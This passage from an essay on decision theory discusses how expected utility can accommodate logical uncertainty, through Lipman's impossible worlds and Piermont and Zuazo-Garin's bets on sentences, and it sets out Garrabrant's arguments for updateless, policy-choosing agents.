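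The obvious remedy, adding impossible worlds where the digit is a 1, gives a limited agent vastly more to compare, because Savage's agent must rank every possible act. Savage's theory also requires sensible preferences after learning any event, which would now include impossible ones. Lipman asks what someone should prefer on learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

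Lipman therefore starts from the agent's preferences given each consistent set of information, and derives the impossible worlds from them. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent but lead to different preferences, he adds a world where one is true and the other false. An agent that prefers the $100 must consider it possible that the box is empty, so the model includes a world where it is empty. Under fairly weak conditions, one can then describe the agent as maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

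One of those conditions rules out much of what limits real reasoners. It requires that if an agent can deduce a second piece of information from a first, and a third from the second, it can also deduce the third from the first. Lipman concedes that this fails for an agent that has time for either deduction but not both. Such an agent is perhaps the most natural example of bounded rationality.

The description also fits so many agents that fitting it is only weak evidence of rationality. Lipman shows that adding worlds can let us describe even a perfect logician who violates Savage's sure-thing principle as an expected-utility maximiser.

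Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, work with bets on sentences. A bet pays *x* if at least one sentence in a set Φ is true. They prove that preferences over such bets satisfy five simple axioms if and only if the value of each bet is

*x* × λ(*t*(Φ)).

Here *t*(Φ) is the set of states in which the agent takes some sentence in Φ to be true, and λ is how likely it considers that set. They call this interpretation-dependent expected utility. The axioms still require preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and unchanged when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. But *t* need not respect logic, so the agent can be uncertain whether the sixth decimal of π is 2, even though this follows from facts it accepts.

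Their method can reveal *which* logical connection someone has missed. Suppose a person in the Linda experiment values three $1 bets at 50, 25 and 12.5 cents. Here are two explanations, with the value each implies for a fourth bet:

| The bet wins if Linda is | Hears "feminist" as "feminist but not a bank teller", and vice versa | Does not see that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller |
|---|---|---|
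| a feminist | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| a feminist bank teller | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| a bank teller | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| a feminist, or a feminist bank teller | 75 cents | 50 cents |

Only the fourth bet can separate the explanations, because someone who sees that every feminist bank teller is a feminist will pay nothing for the extra way to win. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that bets on single sentences are never enough, since an observer who sees only those bets can always suppose that the person's logic is perfect and their probabilities are faulty.

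These models show that expected utility can be reconciled with logical uncertainty if preferences apply to descriptions, but not that such preferences are rational. The person in the first column would pay up to 25 cents to add "or a feminist bank teller" to a bet on "a feminist", even though the addition can never win them anything. To judge whether this is rational, we still need to know how hard it was to see that the two bets are equivalent, as with the patient who responds differently to survival rates and death rates.

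### Choosing a policy in advance

Garrabrant later went further and called expected utility theory itself a mistake. The money pump for independence works only on an agent that, once it has seen how a coin landed, stops caring about what would have happened otherwise. Garrabrant thinks that an agent able to examine and change itself would not stay that way.

Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50. On heads, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

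0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that sees tails and then considers only what it can still affect will refuse. If it had thought about this beforehand, it would have wanted to become an agent that pays. An *updateless* agent has no need to change, because it chooses a whole policy by its initial credences and carries it out. It resembles McClennen's resolute agent, and sticking to the policy pays here as it would for the traveller stranded in the desert.

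An updateless agent can rank policies by expected utility and satisfy independence, and people who write about such agents usually describe them that way. This agent seems to violate the axiom because refusing is better than paying when each is certain, but paying seems better once each is mixed with an equal chance of the heads outcome. The comparison does not test the axiom, because the heads outcome is $1 million in one mixture and nothing in the other.

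The difficulty is explaining why it *should* satisfy independence. Each policy leads to one lottery over outcomes, and the agent picks its favourite only once, so a trader has no pair of conflicting choices to exploit. Any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries is enough to make that choice. The agent never faces a shorter list of policies, though one could ask what it would have chosen from one. Another participant in the discussion replied that some kind of coherence surely belongs in any decision theory, and that neither expected utility nor updatelessness yet has the right kind.

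Garrabrant also defends preferences that rank a lottery above each of its outcomes, which an agent that satisfies the VNM axioms never does. Consider a parent with one toy and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the toy to either child. If the parent reconsiders after the coin has favoured the elder child, another toss looks better than handing the toy over, and so on without end. A parent who adopts the policy "toss once and obey the coin" avoids this. (A defender of independence can say that the fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, much as others say about regret in the Allais choices.)

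Choosing policies in advance is harder when an agent learns something by calculation rather than observation. A Bayesian agent that learns how a coin landed can still evaluate policies by the credences it had before the toss. To do the same after computing a digit of π, an updateless agent would need suitable credences from before the computation. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how to arrange this, because a logical inductor has no prior to return to as a Bayesian does. Its initial credences can be anything, which makes them a poor basis for a lasting policy.
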